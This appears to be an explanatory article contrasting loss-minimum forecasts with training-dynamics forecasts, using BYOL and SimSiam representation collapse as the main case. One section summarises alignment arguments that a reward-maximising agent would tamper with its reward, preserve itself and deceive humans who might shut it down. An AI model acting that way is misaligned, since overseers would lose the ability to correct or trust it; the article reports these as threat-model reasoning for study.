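# Predicting what a trained model will do: the best solution of its loss versus the course of its training

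## What does it mean to predict a trained model from its loss or from its training?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. To train the network, developers choose a loss, also called an objective, which is a number that measures how badly the network does on some data. A program then adjusts the parameters little by little to lower the loss. For a network that estimates house prices, the loss might be the average squared difference between the estimate and the sale price. For a language model, it measures how badly the model predicts the next word of a text. In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a score for its actions, called a reward. A reward is like a loss with the sign reversed, so training raises it.

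People often want to predict what a network will be like before anyone has trained it, or how it will behave in situations where nobody has tested it. One way is to work out which network would have the lowest possible loss and expect training to produce it. Another is to follow the training procedure from its starting point, update by update, to the network it produces. The two predictions often agree, but in one well-studied branch of machine learning, training produces good networks even though the network with the lowest possible loss is useless.

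### Water on a landscape

Picture hilly country. Every spot on the map stands for one setting of the parameters, and the altitude of the spot is the loss. (A real network has millions or billions of parameters, so the real map has that many directions instead of two.) A drop of rain lands somewhere, usually at random, and runs down the steepest slope. That is gradient descent. The gradient is the list of slopes, one per parameter, and each update takes a small step against it:

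θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient, and η for the step size, or learning rate.

The water ends in a hollow. The bottom of any hollow is a local minimum, and the lowest ground in the country is the global optimum. Many spots may tie for lowest, as on a flat valley floor. The ground that drains into a hollow is its basin. An equilibrium is any point where the updates vanish, so water placed there stays put. The bottom of a hollow is an equilibrium, and so is the exact top of a hill, though the slightest nudge there sends the water away. Here, an equilibrium is stable if training that starts close to it ends up at it.

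### What each forecast requires

One simple way to predict what a trained model will do is to find the solution with the lowest loss and expect the model to match it. The forecaster needs to know the loss and have some idea of what the network can represent, but can ignore the starting point, the learning rate and the length of training. When the loss has a single minimum, as in fitting a straight line by least squares, ignoring these details does no harm, because training leads to the same solution from any starting point. The method is also appealing for systems that nobody has built yet, because their training can't be observed.

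Predicting a model by following its updates from the starting point requires knowing much more than the loss. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) list the network's architecture, the data, the loss, and the update rule together with the initial parameters. Researchers can observe all of these and record every parameter and gradient during training, but prediction is still hard because there are so many parameters and they influence one another in nonlinear ways. Simon and colleagues nevertheless expect a "mechanics" of learning to emerge, with equations of motion for networks like those physics has for bodies, and they give AI safety as one reason to want it. For now, theorists who use this approach mostly study simplified networks. Their predictions are exact for those networks, but experiments are needed to check whether real networks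 behave the same way.

### A loss whose best solution is useless

The forecasts differ in self-supervised learning, which means learning from data without human labels. Its central part is an encoder, a network that turns an input such as a photograph into a list of numbers, called its encoding. A good encoding lets a simple classifier tell cats from mountains using only those numbers. Since there are no labels, the developers make two altered copies of each picture, called views, by randomly cropping, flipping, blurring or changing the colours. They then train the encoder to give both views matching encodings. Meta AI's *Demystifying a key self-supervised learning technique* (2021) gives the example of a cat photo in colour and the same photo in black and white. An encoder that gives both the same numbers has to ignore the colour, and the developers hope it still encodes that the photo shows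 a cat.

There is a much easier way to make the views match. Let f be the encoder and let x and x′ be two views of one picture. Suppose f returns the same list c for every picture there is. Then

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖² = ‖c − c‖² = 0

and a squared distance cannot go below zero. The constant encoder is a global optimum, and it contains no information about any picture. A classifier built on it can only guess, as Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse*, point out: with N equally common classes it is right one time in N. A solution like this, which scores perfectly while doing nothing useful, is a degenerate solution. The particular failure in which every input gets the same output is complete collapse.

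Collapse can also be partial. If each encoding is treated as a point in space, complete collapse puts all the points in the same place. In dimensional collapse, as defined in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (Jing, Vincent and colleagues, 2021), the points remain distinct but occupy only a lower-dimensional part of the space, like a flat sheet within a room. The numbers in the encoding are then partly redundant. For example, if the second is always twice the first, it adds no information. To detect this, Jing and colleagues computed how far the encodings of many images spread in each independent direction. In a network with encodings of 128 numbers, the spread had dropped to zero in some directions.

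Contrastive learning, the older defence against complete collapse, adds a term to the loss that pushes the encodings of different pictures apart, so a constant encoder scores badly. Non-contrastive learning leaves that term out, so a constant encoder still gets a perfect score. Two non-contrastive systems nevertheless learned useful encodings. *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020) introduced BYOL, and *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (Chen and He, 2020) introduced SimSiam. Their designs share two parts, and BYOL has a third.

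The predictor is a small extra network g applied to only one side of the comparison. It predicts one view's encoding from the other's, so the loss now compares g(f(x)) with f(x′). The degenerate solution remains, because a constant encoder still gets a loss of zero if g passes its input through unchanged.

Stop-gradient changes how the program computes the update. Both sides of the comparison depend on the encoder's parameters, and an ordinary gradient accounts for both. With stop-gradient, the calculation treats the target f(x′) as a constant.

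BYOL goes further and computes its targets with a separate, slowly changing copy of the encoder, a moving-average target. If θ are the encoder's parameters and ξ the copy's, then after each step

ξ ← τξ + (1 − τ)θ

with τ starting at 0.996, so that the copy at first moves 0.4% of the way towards the current encoder at every step. Grill and colleagues took the idea from reinforcement learning, where such copies keep the targets steady.

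### The same loss under two update rules

A model small enough to work out by hand makes the difference plain. Let each view be a single number, x for one and y for the other. The encoder multiplies its input by w and the predictor multiplies by b. This is the one-number version of the linear network in Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs*. The loss is

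L = ½ · average of (bwx − wy)² = ½w² · average of (bx − y)²

The best-scoring solution is w = 0, an encoder that returns zero for everything.

Under ordinary gradient descent, the slope of the loss with respect to w is w times the average of (bx − y)². With a small learning rate, each update therefore multiplies w by a number slightly below one. Unless y is an exact multiple of x across the whole dataset, w shrinks to zero, so both ways of forecasting lead to the same prediction, collapse. Tian and colleagues proved the corresponding result for full-sized linear networks under some extra assumptions. Ponce, Terver and colleagues (2025) later removed those assumptions in *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*.

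With stop-gradient the target wy counts as a constant, and the slope becomes

w · b · (b · average of x² − average of xy)

Two views of one picture resemble each other, so the average of xy is positive. When b lies between zero and the ratio of the average of xy to the average of x², this expression has the opposite sign to w, so the update moves w away from zero. For a fixed b, that step raises the loss. This movement also depends on the predictor. Fixing b at 1 is equivalent to removing the predictor, and if the two views are produced in the same way, 1 is greater than the ratio, so w shrinks again.

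The loss is the same function of w and b in both calculations. Yao and colleagues make the general point that stop-gradient leaves the loss landscape unchanged but alters the update at each point, so that updates no longer follow the steepest descent. In the picture of the hills, this is like adding a wind. Water can now come to rest partway up a slope, where the wind cancels the downhill pull of gravity. That spot is an equilibrium of the training procedure but not a minimum of the loss.

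The outcome also depends on where training starts. Ponce and colleagues simulated stop-gradient training with one-number inputs and two-number encodings, adding a small penalty on large parameters. They ran it from fifteen random starting points, keeping the data and the update rule the same. One run shrank to the zero encoder, and the others settled on a circle of encoders that had not collapsed. So even with stop-gradient training, the degenerate solution had a basin of attraction, and someone who knew the loss and the update rule but not the starting point could only have given the odds of each outcome.

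### Three ways the best solution can mislead

A forecast from the best solution of a loss can go wrong for three separate reasons.

1. There are many best solutions, and the loss does not choose between them. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) documents this in medical imaging and several other fields: one training pipeline can return many models with equally strong test scores that behave very differently once in use.

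2. Training does not reach the best solution, because it settles in a higher hollow or stops on the way down. Developers routinely end a training run long before the very long-run behaviour of the updates could appear.

3. The update rule does not pursue the best solution. In a generative adversarial network, one network produces fake images while another learns to tell them from real ones, and Grill and colleagues cite this as a familiar case in which there is no single loss that the two networks jointly minimise.

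When many solutions tie for the lowest loss, a training procedure's tendency to find some of them and not others is its implicit bias. If a run missed the degenerate solution only because it stopped early, training for longer may still lead there, but more training need not change anything if the updates were heading elsewhere.

Real cases are not always easy to classify. Wen and Li (2022), in *The Mechanism of Prediction Head in Non-contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, call the survival of useful encoders one of the most typical examples of implicit bias, which would make it a matter of selection among solutions. But Ponce and colleagues proved, for squared-distance losses and under mild conditions, that the stop-gradient updates do not in general follow the gradient of any smooth function. That result casts doubt on a more basic assumption, that the procedure minimises something at all.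 Either way, Wen and Li are right that a theory built only on the minima of the loss cannot explain these networks, and that one has to study how training picks its solutions.

### The same inference in arguments about AI alignment

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend. Many arguments in the field have the form "the objective rewards X, so the trained system will do X". Both people who expect disaster and people trying to prevent it make such arguments.

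*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an agent that aims to maximise its reward would be dangerous. A computer stores the reward as a number in memory. An agent that could overwrite this number would get the maximum reward forever without doing its tasks, so tampering is the rational choice for an agent with that aim. Humans who discovered the tampering would shut the agent down, so the paper concludes that the agent would also have reason to preserve itself and deceive them.

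In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) describe how a developer might one day argue that a system is honest. Two AI systems debate the answer to a question, a human judges the debate, and the verdict determines the training reward. The designers choose the rules so that honesty is the equilibrium strategy, meaning that when both debaters play their best responses, neither could earn more reward by answering dishonestly. Training should bring the systems close to that equilibrium, and therefore close to honesty. Buhl and colleagues call this an "asymptotic guarantee" or "incentives" argument. They say a developer must defend four claims, the first of which is that training has reached an approximate equilibrium.

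Some people expect future AI systems to seek reward for its own sake, others expect them to have a patchwork of habits shaped by reward, and others expect them to pursue an almost arbitrary long-term goal. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* notes that people justify all three predictions in the same way, by arguing that a system with that motivation would behave in ways that reinforcement learning scores highly.

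## What did BYOL and SimSiam show about a loss whose best solution is useless?

In early 2020, the best self-supervised systems for photographs were contrastive. They had to push apart the encodings of many different pictures at every training step, so their developers used very large batches or stored old encodings. Grill and colleagues at DeepMind wanted to find out whether pushing encodings apart was necessary at all.

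Both papers tested their encoders mainly on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The researchers first train the encoder without labels and freeze its parameters. They then train a linear classifier on the encodings, using labels, and measure how often it names the right class for photographs it has not seen. A collapsed encoder allows only random guessing, which scores 0.1%.

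### Learning from a random network

BYOL grew out of an odd result. Grill and colleagues took an untrained network with random parameters, and a classifier on its outputs scored 1.4%. They kept this network fixed and trained a second one to predict, from one view of a picture, the fixed network's output for another view. A classifier on the second network's outputs scored 18.8%.

The trained network is still a poor encoder, but it is far better than the network it learned from. Collapse is not a danger here, because the targets differ from picture to picture and a constant output can't match them all. Grill and colleagues call this improvement "the core motivation for BYOL". If a network can become better than the one that supplies its targets, it can supply the targets for a third network, which may be better again.

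BYOL does this continuously instead of in rounds, by having the target network slowly follow the one being trained. This makes the degenerate solution possible again, because the targets can now change and both networks can end up giving one constant output for every input.

### How BYOL trains

The learning network, which Grill and colleagues call the online network, has three parts. An encoder turns the picture into 2,048 numbers, a small network called the projector reduces these to 256, and the predictor guesses the target from them. The target network has its own encoder and projector but no predictor. A training step goes like this:

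1. Make two views of each picture in a batch of 4,096.
2. Put one view through the online network to get a prediction p, and the other through the target network to get a target z′.
3. Scale p and z′ to length one and take the squared distance between them, which equals 2 − 2·cos(p, z′). Here cos is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, so the loss is zero when they point the same way.
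4. Swap the views, repeat, and add the two losses.
5. Change the online network's parameters, and only those, to lower the total.
6. Move the target network's parameters slightly towards the online network's, by the moving-average rule.

The rate τ in that rule rose to 1 during training, so the target had stopped changing by the end. After 1,000 passes through ImageNet, Grill and colleagues kept only the online encoder.

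BYOL scored 74.3% with ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, as its encoder. The best earlier self-supervised result with that encoder was 73.0%, and SimCLR, a well-known contrastive system, had scored 69.3%. Ordinary training with labels gave 76.5%, or 78.9% with the strongest recipe. BYOL also depended less on batch size than SimCLR did. In shorter runs, cutting the batch from 4,096 to 256 lowered BYOL's score by 0.7 percentage points and SimCLR's by 3.6.

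So BYOL, whose loss has a useless global optimum, outperformed systems whose losses rule that optimum out. Grill and colleagues acknowledged that BYOL's updates still have undesirable equilibria. They also conjectured that no loss exists for which gradient descent on both networks' parameters would reproduce those updates. Step 5 lowers the loss for the current targets, but step 6 changes the targets whether or not that lowers the loss. The later proof by Ponce and colleagues addresses this conjecture.

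### SimSiam and the run that reached the minimum

Chen and He, at Facebook AI Research, made the system simpler. SimSiam has no moving average and no second set of parameters. The same encoder f, with its projector included, handles both views, and each update takes five steps:

1. Make two views of a picture, x₁ and x₂.
2. Encode both: z₁ = f(x₁) and z₂ = f(x₂).
3. Apply the predictor to both: p₁ = g(z₁) and p₂ = g(z₂).
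4. Compute the loss L = −½cos(p₁, z₂) − ½cos(p₂, z₁), treating z₂ in the first term and z₁ in the second as constants.
5. Update f and g by gradient descent.

The lowest value this loss can take is −1, when every prediction points exactly the same way as its target.

Chen and He then trained the system with and without the stop-gradient in step 4, for 100 passes through ImageNet each time, changing nothing else. Without the stop-gradient, the loss fell to −1 almost immediately, and the encoder scored 0.1%. With it, the loss stayed higher and the encoder scored 67.7%, which varied little over five runs.

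A network whose training has diverged would also score about 0.1%, the level of chance, so that score alone does not prove collapse. Chen and He therefore scaled each output to length one and measured how much each of its 2,048 numbers varied across pictures. Without stop-gradient the variation was zero, so every picture had the same encoding. With stop-gradient the standard deviation was close to 1/√2048, or about 0.022, roughly the value expected if the encodings were spread evenly over all directions.

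This comparison answers questions that BYOL's success had left open. With ordinary gradients, SimSiam's network soon collapsed, which shows that gradient descent can find the degenerate solution and that the architecture does not prevent it. Both runs used the same loss, and the run that reached the lower value produced the useless encoder, so choosing between them by training loss would have selected the wrong one.

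In these experiments, a high loss went with a useless encoder, just as a very low loss did. When Chen and He froze the predictor at its random starting values, the loss remained high and the encoder scored only 1.5%. This happened because the training didn't converge, rather than because of a collapse.

Yao and colleagues later found the same mismatch in a small network trained to classify handwritten digits. Without stop-gradient, the loss kept falling to extremely low values while the network's encodings of different digits became more similar. With stop-gradient, the loss levelled off sooner, the encodings stayed distinct, and accuracy on the training data remained high.

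Ponce and colleagues trained encoders on video clips for 300,000 updates, using stop-gradient in one run and a moving-average target in another. In both runs, the loss was lowest early on, but accuracy at recognising actions kept rising for a time before falling in the stop-gradient run and levelling off in the other. Keeping the version with the lowest loss, as is common in machine learning, would therefore have given a worse encoder than one produced later in training. The updates did not shrink towards zero in either run, so the useful encoders were not at an equilibrium.

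### Is the moving average necessary?

Grill and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a system to see whether the rest still works. After 300 passes, the full BYOL scored 72.5%, but removing the predictor while keeping the moving-average target reduced the score to 0.2%. Chen and He got 0.1% from SimSiam without a predictor and explained the result for their version of the loss. Without a predictor, the two halves of the loss compare the same two encodings, and stop-gradient removes half of the gradient from each. The remaining gradient points in the same direction as the ordinary gradient but is half the size, so the network moves toward collapse as it would without stop-gradient.

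The moving average, which makes the target change slowly, turned out not to be necessary to prevent collapse. The first version of Grill and colleagues' paper had suggested that it was, because the score was 0.3% when the online network itself supplied the targets. SimSiam avoided collapse without a slow target, and at about the same time Grill and colleagues revised their account. They copied the online network into the target at every step, kept the gradient from flowing through the targets, and raised the predictor's learning rate. The encoder scored 5.5% at the normal rate, 62.8% when the rate was doubled for the predictor alone, and 66.9% when it was increased tenfold.

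(The revised paper is not consistent about the starting figure. Its main table still has 0.3% for a copied target with stop-gradient, but the more detailed tables in the appendix have 5.5% for that case and 0.3% for the case where gradients flow through both sides. The lower number probably belongs to the second.)

Grill and colleagues hypothesize, plausibly, that a slow target gives the predictor time to adapt, and that a predictor that learns faster does not need a slow target. The moving average still improves the encoder in long runs. When Chen and He trained both systems themselves, SimSiam led by 68.1% to 66.5% after 100 passes, but BYOL led by 74.3% to 71.3% after 800.

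### Why the ablations do not explain the result

If a system fails without some part, that part is needed in that set-up, but the failure doesn't show what the part does. Researchers working on BYOL more than once inferred a part's function from such a failure and were wrong.

The AI company Imbue accidentally left out batch normalisation when it built its own version of BYOL, as it reported in *Understanding self-supervised and contrastive learning with "Bootstrap Your Own Latent" (BYOL)* (2020). This common component rescales the numbers inside a network using their average and spread over the current batch, so the output for one picture depends partly on the others. After ten passes over a smaller dataset, STL-10, the encoder scored 57.7% with batch normalisation and 28.3% without it, about the same as an untrained network. Without it, encodings of different pictures had a cosine similarity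 of 0.9999. A similar component that uses only one picture at a time did not help. Imbue inferred that batch normalisation compares each picture with the average picture, and that BYOL was therefore doing contrastive learning indirectly.

BYOL would have been a much less interesting case if batch normalisation had been pushing pictures apart. Richemond, Grill and colleagues (2020) tested this in *BYOL works even without batch statistics*. They confirmed that BYOL scored 0.1% on ImageNet with all batch normalisation removed. But when they used a single batch before training to set the starting scale of each layer, then trained without batch normalisation, it scored 65.7%. With a different pair of normalisation methods, neither of which lets one picture affect another, it scored 73.9%, almost equal to the original 74.3%.

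So the comparison between pictures was not essential. Richemond and colleagues think batch normalisation mainly makes up for badly scaled starting parameters, which do more harm in BYOL than in most systems because they also produce bad targets. This fits Chen and He's finding that removing batch normalisation from SimSiam's projector and predictor reduced accuracy to 34.6% but did not cause collapse.

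Chen and He had their own explanation for stop-gradient. Suppose each picture has a target encoding, stored separately from the network. One could train the encoder towards the stored targets, recompute the targets with the improved encoder, and repeat. The targets are constants while the encoder is learning, and stop-gradient also treats them as constants. SimSiam would be a version of this procedure that recomputes the targets after every update. To test this, they recomputed the targets only every 10 or 100 updates, and accuracy rose slightly. They also suggested that the predictor estimates the average encoding over all possible views of a picture, because the ideal target would be that average and SimSiam uses only one view. Storing a running average for each picture gave 55.0% accuracy without a predictor.

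*How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) disputes the idea that the predictor's role is to average over views. If it were, averaging directly over many views should work too, but the encoder collapsed with both 10 and 25 views of each picture. Another experiment kept both the predictor and stop-gradient but moved the stop-gradient to the other side, so that the encoder learned only through the target and not through the predictor. The encoder collapsed again, and accuracy fell from 66.62% to 1%. An explanation therefore has to account for how the components are arranged as well as which ones are present.

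The idea that the predictor must always be close to the best possible one has a similar weakness. In its favour, Grill and colleagues reached 52.5% accuracy without the moving average by computing the best linear predictor afresh for each batch. But Tian and colleagues point out that updating the predictor too often made the results worse in Chen and He's experiments.

Most of these experiments also used one family of image networks, often in a single size. Li, Efros and Pathak, in *Understanding Collapse in Non-Contrastive Siamese Representation Learning*, later found that SimSiam is extremely sensitive to model size, so ingredients that work for ResNet-50 may not work for other networks.

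Chen and He wrote that their account concerned what SimSiam might be optimising and did not explain why collapse fails to happen. Their best guess was that training that starts from varied encodings may have trouble reaching constant ones. A randomly initialised network almost certainly gives different outputs for different pictures, and no update adjusts all the targets together to make them agree. An ablation can't test this guess very well, because it shows where a run ended but not why it ended there. Tian and colleagues instead wrote down the equations for the updates in a network simple enough to solve.

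## Why does training not end at the loss's best solution?

The two-parameter network sketched earlier can end up either collapsed or useful, and it is small enough that one can calculate the border between the two outcomes. Here a stands for the encoder's parameter, previously w, and b for the predictor's. Real systems also use weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters from growing large, so the loss has a second term:

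L = ½ · average of (bax − ay)² + ½λ(a² + b²)

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Write ρ for the average of x², τ for the average of xy and σ for the average of y². Multiplying out the square gives

L = ½a²(ρb² − 2τb + σ) + ½λ(a² + b²)

This is zero when a = b = 0 and positive otherwise, so the collapsed encoder is still the global optimum. Ponce and colleagues plotted training paths for ρ = 3, τ = 2 and λ = 0.1. The calculations below use the same values and set σ = 3 so that the two views vary equally.

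### Ordinary gradient descent shrinks the encoder

As in the earlier sketch, ordinary gradient descent shrinks the encoder whatever the predictor does. With weight decay, the slope of the loss with respect to a is

a · (average of (bx − y)² + λ)

In the example, the average of (bx − y)² equals 3b² − 4b + 3, which never falls below 5/3. With a learning rate of 0.1, every update shrinks a by more than 17%, so after 20 updates at most about 2% of it is left. The proof by Ponce and colleagues for full-sized linear networks is the same calculation with matrices.

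Apart from weight decay, the bracket is the error that remains when the predictor guesses one view from the other. This error drives the collapse. Yao and colleagues found something similar in a different model, where training pulls each sample's encoding towards that of its class label, which can also move. The encodings stay apart if every sample fits its class, but if a small share of samples fits no class consistently, accuracy rises quickly and then the encodings slowly draw together. Noisy labels or limited network capacity are enough to produce such samples, so most real datasets probably have some.

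### Stop-gradient adds a second resting point

With stop-gradient and a small learning rate, the updates are close to a continuous motion with these speeds:

da/dt = a(τb − ρb² − λ)

db/dt = a²(τ − ρb) − λb

Here t is training time, and one unit of it is ten updates at a learning rate of 0.1. Multiply the first equation by a and the second by b. Both now contain the term a²b(τ − ρb), so subtracting one from the other removes it and leaves

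d(a² − b²)/dt = −2λ(a² − b²)

The difference between a² and b² therefore decays to zero at a rate that does not depend on the data, so the encoder and the predictor are equally large at any equilibrium. Tian and colleagues proved the matrix version of this balance law for linear networks.

Now suppose that a = b. The first equation says that a stops changing either at zero or where

ρa² − τa + λ = 0

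In the example, this equation is 3a² − 2a + 0.1 = 0, and its solutions are about 0.054 and 0.612. Each solution has a mirror image, with a < 0 and b > 0, that is just as good an encoder.

| a = b | Training that starts nearby on this line | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | moves towards this point | 0 |
| 0.054 | moves away from it | 0.004 |
| 0.612 | moves towards it | 0.351 |

If training starts at a = b = 0.05, the first update lowers a to 0.04996, and a keeps falling towards zero, passing 0.01 after about 410 updates. If training starts at a = b = 0.06, the first update raises a to 0.06006. Growth is slow at first because the start is so close to the border, and a takes about 180 updates to reach 0.1. It reaches 0.5 only about 100 updates later, then settles at 0.612.

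The loss rises from 0.005 to 0.351, about 66-fold, in the run that produces a useful encoder, and falls from 0.004 to zero in the run that collapses.

When a and b differ, the sign of the predictor b also matters. While b is negative, the bracket in the first equation is negative, so a shrinks. Even a large encoder can therefore collapse if its predictor starts out negative enough.

The two methods differ by one term, a(σ − τb), which is part of the ordinary slope with respect to a but which stop-gradient leaves out. This term comes from the target. The encoder can reduce the error by shrinking all its encodings, which makes the target smaller. At the useful point, the other terms of the slope cancel exactly, and the missing one equals 1.09. Switching off stop-gradient there would shrink a by more than half within four updates.

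### How strong weight decay changes the outcome

Non-zero equilibria exist only if τ² is at least 4ρλ, which in the example means that λ is at most 1/3. As λ rises to 1/3, the border and the useful point approach each other and meet. Above 1/3, every start ends in collapse. With no weight decay (λ = 0), the border is at zero, and any positive start with a = b grows to 2/3. The collapsed encoder therefore has a basin on this line only because of weight decay, though weight decay also removes any initial imbalance between encoder and predictor during training.

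Real networks do not follow the model here. In *Feature Normalization Prevents Collapse of Non-contrastive Learning Dynamics*, Bao (2025) trained SimSiam on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures, with much heavier weight decay than usual, and it did not collapse. Bao attributes this to scaling encodings to length one, which the squared-distance model leaves out. In a linear model with this scaling, a stable, useful equilibrium can appear during training even if none existed for the initial parameters. This is probably because weight decay shrinks the encodings, and dividing by a smaller length strengthens the learning signal relative to the penalty.

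Bao also reports that BYOL and SimSiam collapse immediately in practice if the plain squared distance replaces the scaled version. So the two-parameter model shows how an update rule can avoid the best solution of its loss, but its numerical thresholds can't be used to predict how real systems behave. Bao's analysis also relies on strong assumptions, including Gaussian data, a symmetric predictor and very high-dimensional encodings.

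### From one number to many

Encodings in real systems contain hundreds of numbers, so Tian and colleagues split the problem into many small ones. A set of encodings varies along certain independent directions, and a symmetric linear predictor stretches or shrinks its input along directions of its own. They showed that, under certain conditions, training turns the predictor's directions until they match those of the encodings. After that, each direction has an encoder strength and a predictor strength that follow equations much like the two above, and some directions can grow while others collapse.

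The conditions include a linear encoder, a symmetric predictor, and data that varies equally in every direction. Photographs don't vary that way. Still, Meta AI reports that when researchers trained an 18-layer nonlinear network on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs, the directions also aligned, almost perfectly after about 50 passes through the data.

They then used the theory to build DirectPred, a method that computes the predictor from the correlations among the encodings instead of training it. After 300 passes through ImageNet, DirectPred beat BYOL on one measure, placing the right class among its five best guesses for 0.2 percentage points more of the pictures. This is good evidence that an aligned predictor is enough to learn useful encodings, but weaker evidence that alignment explains what an ordinary, trained predictor contributes.

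### Updates that are not the gradient of any function

Ponce and colleagues proved that, for smooth networks with a linear last layer, stop-gradient updates do not in general follow the gradient of any smooth function.

The proof uses a simple property of smooth landscapes. Someone walking north finds that the east–west slope changes at a certain rate. Someone walking east from the same spot finds that the north–south slope changes at exactly the same rate. Any update rule that follows the gradient of a smooth function must pass this test. For the example, the quantities that play the part of slopes are

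P = a(ρb² − τb + λ) and Q = a²(ρb − τ) + λb

P changes with b at the rate a(2ρb − τ), while Q changes with a at the rate a(2ρb − 2τ). For P and Q to be the slopes of a single loss function, these rates would have to be equal. They differ by τa, which is zero only if the encoder has collapsed or the views are unrelated, so otherwise no loss function has these slopes.

For larger networks, the mismatch could vanish for some special dataset, but Ponce and colleagues show that an arbitrarily small change to the data brings it back. This is what "in general" means in their theorems. The result covers both moving-average targets and stop-gradient.

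A separate theorem concerns the original loss. Its argument adds random noise to y, independent of x. The averages ρ and τ stay the same, and the stop-gradient updates depend on the data only through these averages, so the equilibria do not move. But the noise increases σ, which changes the slope of the loss at those equilibria. Even if an equilibrium happened to be a minimum for one dataset, it would not be one for a slightly noisier dataset.

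The useful point in the example minimizes the loss only with respect to the predictor, with the encoder held fixed. When the encoder can change too, the loss has a slope of 1.09 there, so the point isn't a local minimum and ordinary gradient descent would not come to rest at it. This corrects Meta AI's 2021 description, which accompanied the early theory and said that training "converges to a useful local minimum but not the global trivial one". Someone who searched the loss for good local minima would never find this encoder.

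### How often the useful point wins

Ponce and colleagues also measured how often training reaches a useful equilibrium. They repeated their small simulations 10,000 times, this time randomizing the data averages and weight decay as well as the starting parameters. Every run converged. Training ended at a useful encoder in 92.8% of runs with a moving-average target and 82.0% with stop-gradient, and the rest ended at zero.

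Only about half of the cases drawn at random from the paper's ranges satisfy τ² ≥ 4ρλ, and the others have no useful equilibrium, so the percentages presumably refer to the cases that have one. The comparison between the methods is still informative, because stop-gradient and the moving average have the same equilibria. The gap of almost eleven points between them must therefore come from the paths that training takes towards those equilibria.

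Ponce and colleagues also proved that linear networks have useful equilibria if weight decay is weak enough, though the data may need a tiny change first. They state that these equilibria are in general stable when inputs have more than one number, so longer training would not undo a good encoder. That claim seems too strong. If an input consists of two unrelated numbers, each can follow the scalar equations separately, so one can be at the unstable value of 0.054 while the other is at 0.612. This combination would remain unstable after a slight change to the data. Other useful equilibria are stable, however, and a linear network that has settled at one of them stays there.

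It is less clear whether real networks settle at a resting point. In the video experiment described earlier, the parameters were still moving after 300,000 updates. But Ponce and colleagues had simplified the training recipe and kept the learning rate fixed, whereas the original recipe lowers it over time. With random batches and a fixed learning rate, parameters keep jittering even around an ordinary minimum, so these parameters may have been moving around a resting point. The late fall in accuracy in the stop-gradient run is harder to explain as jitter.

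### A quantity that training conserves

Other theoretical work examines what training leaves unchanged along the way, instead of where it ends. In *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022) studied systems that learn by predicting the encoding of their environment's next state from the encoding of the current one. A constant encoder gets a perfect score on this task too.

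They assume that the predictor is always the best linear one for the current encoder. The errors of such a predictor are uncorrelated with the encodings it receives, because otherwise a small adjustment could use the correlation to reduce the errors. Let Φ be the matrix that holds the encoding of every state, P the predictor's matrix and e the error. The stop-gradient update then satisfies

Φᵀ · dΦ/dt = −2 · (average of encoding × eᵀ) · Pᵀ = 0

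ΦᵀΦ therefore never changes, so training can only rotate the encoding as a whole. This matrix, which Tang and colleagues call the covariance, measures how large each number in the encoding is across all the states and how much the numbers overlap. If the numbers start out different, they cannot all become the same, and none can shrink to zero.

In the two-parameter example, this protection against collapse also prevents learning. Without weight decay, the best predictor is b = τ/ρ, which makes da/dt zero, so the encoder stops changing. Because the encoder is a single number, it can't learn by rotating either.

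Rotation can be useful in richer problems. Tang and colleagues proved that training never reduces a measure of how much the encoding captures about the transitions if moving from one state to another is as likely as moving back, all states are equally common, and the numbers in the encoding start out unrelated and equally large. When the transitions were not symmetric, the measure sometimes fell. In one three-state example, it hardly changed.

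The conservation law holds only with an exactly optimal predictor, a stop-gradient, no weight decay, infinitely small updates and an encoder that stores a separate encoding for each state. Real systems meet these conditions only roughly. In Tang and colleagues' simulations of 100 random environments, removing the stop-gradient or adding noise to the predictor made two-number encodings begin to collapse. Encodings also partly collapsed when the learning rate was not very small. In real image networks, Tian and colleagues got poor results when they plugged in an optimal predictor directly.

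### A function that falls along the path

In *PEIRA*, Arbel, Terver and Ponce (2026) kept the optimal linear predictor but added weight decay and allowed the encoders to be almost any functions of the two views. They proved that stop-gradient training then always converges if the correlations described below are all different.

The solutions have a statistical meaning. Take the function of one view and the function of the other that correlate most strongly, then the most strongly correlated pair unrelated to the first, and so on. Each pair has a correlation c, and training can keep it only if c² is at least 4λ. The strength with which a stable solution keeps it depends on

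½(c + √(c² − 4λ))

With ρ = 1 and τ = c, this formula gives the useful point in the two-parameter example. Stable solutions keep the most strongly correlated pairs first, which is a good description of an encoder that records what two views of a picture have in common. But some stable solutions keep fewer pairs than they could, and the encoder that returns zero for every input is also stable. With weight decay, the conservation law no longer holds, and collapse is possible again.

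The proof of convergence uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that never rises during training. This may seem to contradict the theorem that the updates follow no gradient, but a path can go downhill all the way without ever taking the steepest route. The example has a simple version of such a function. On the line a = b, training always moves downhill on the curve

V(a) = ¾a⁴ − ⅔a³ + 0.05a²

The curve has a dip at zero, where V is 0, a very low hump at 0.054, and a deeper dip at 0.612, where V is about −0.029. The useful encoder is therefore the best solution on the line when measured by V. But V is not the loss that the developers wrote down, and finding it required working out the updates first. Even V does not determine the outcome by itself, because a run that starts at 0.05 still ends in the shallower dip.

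### Competing explanations

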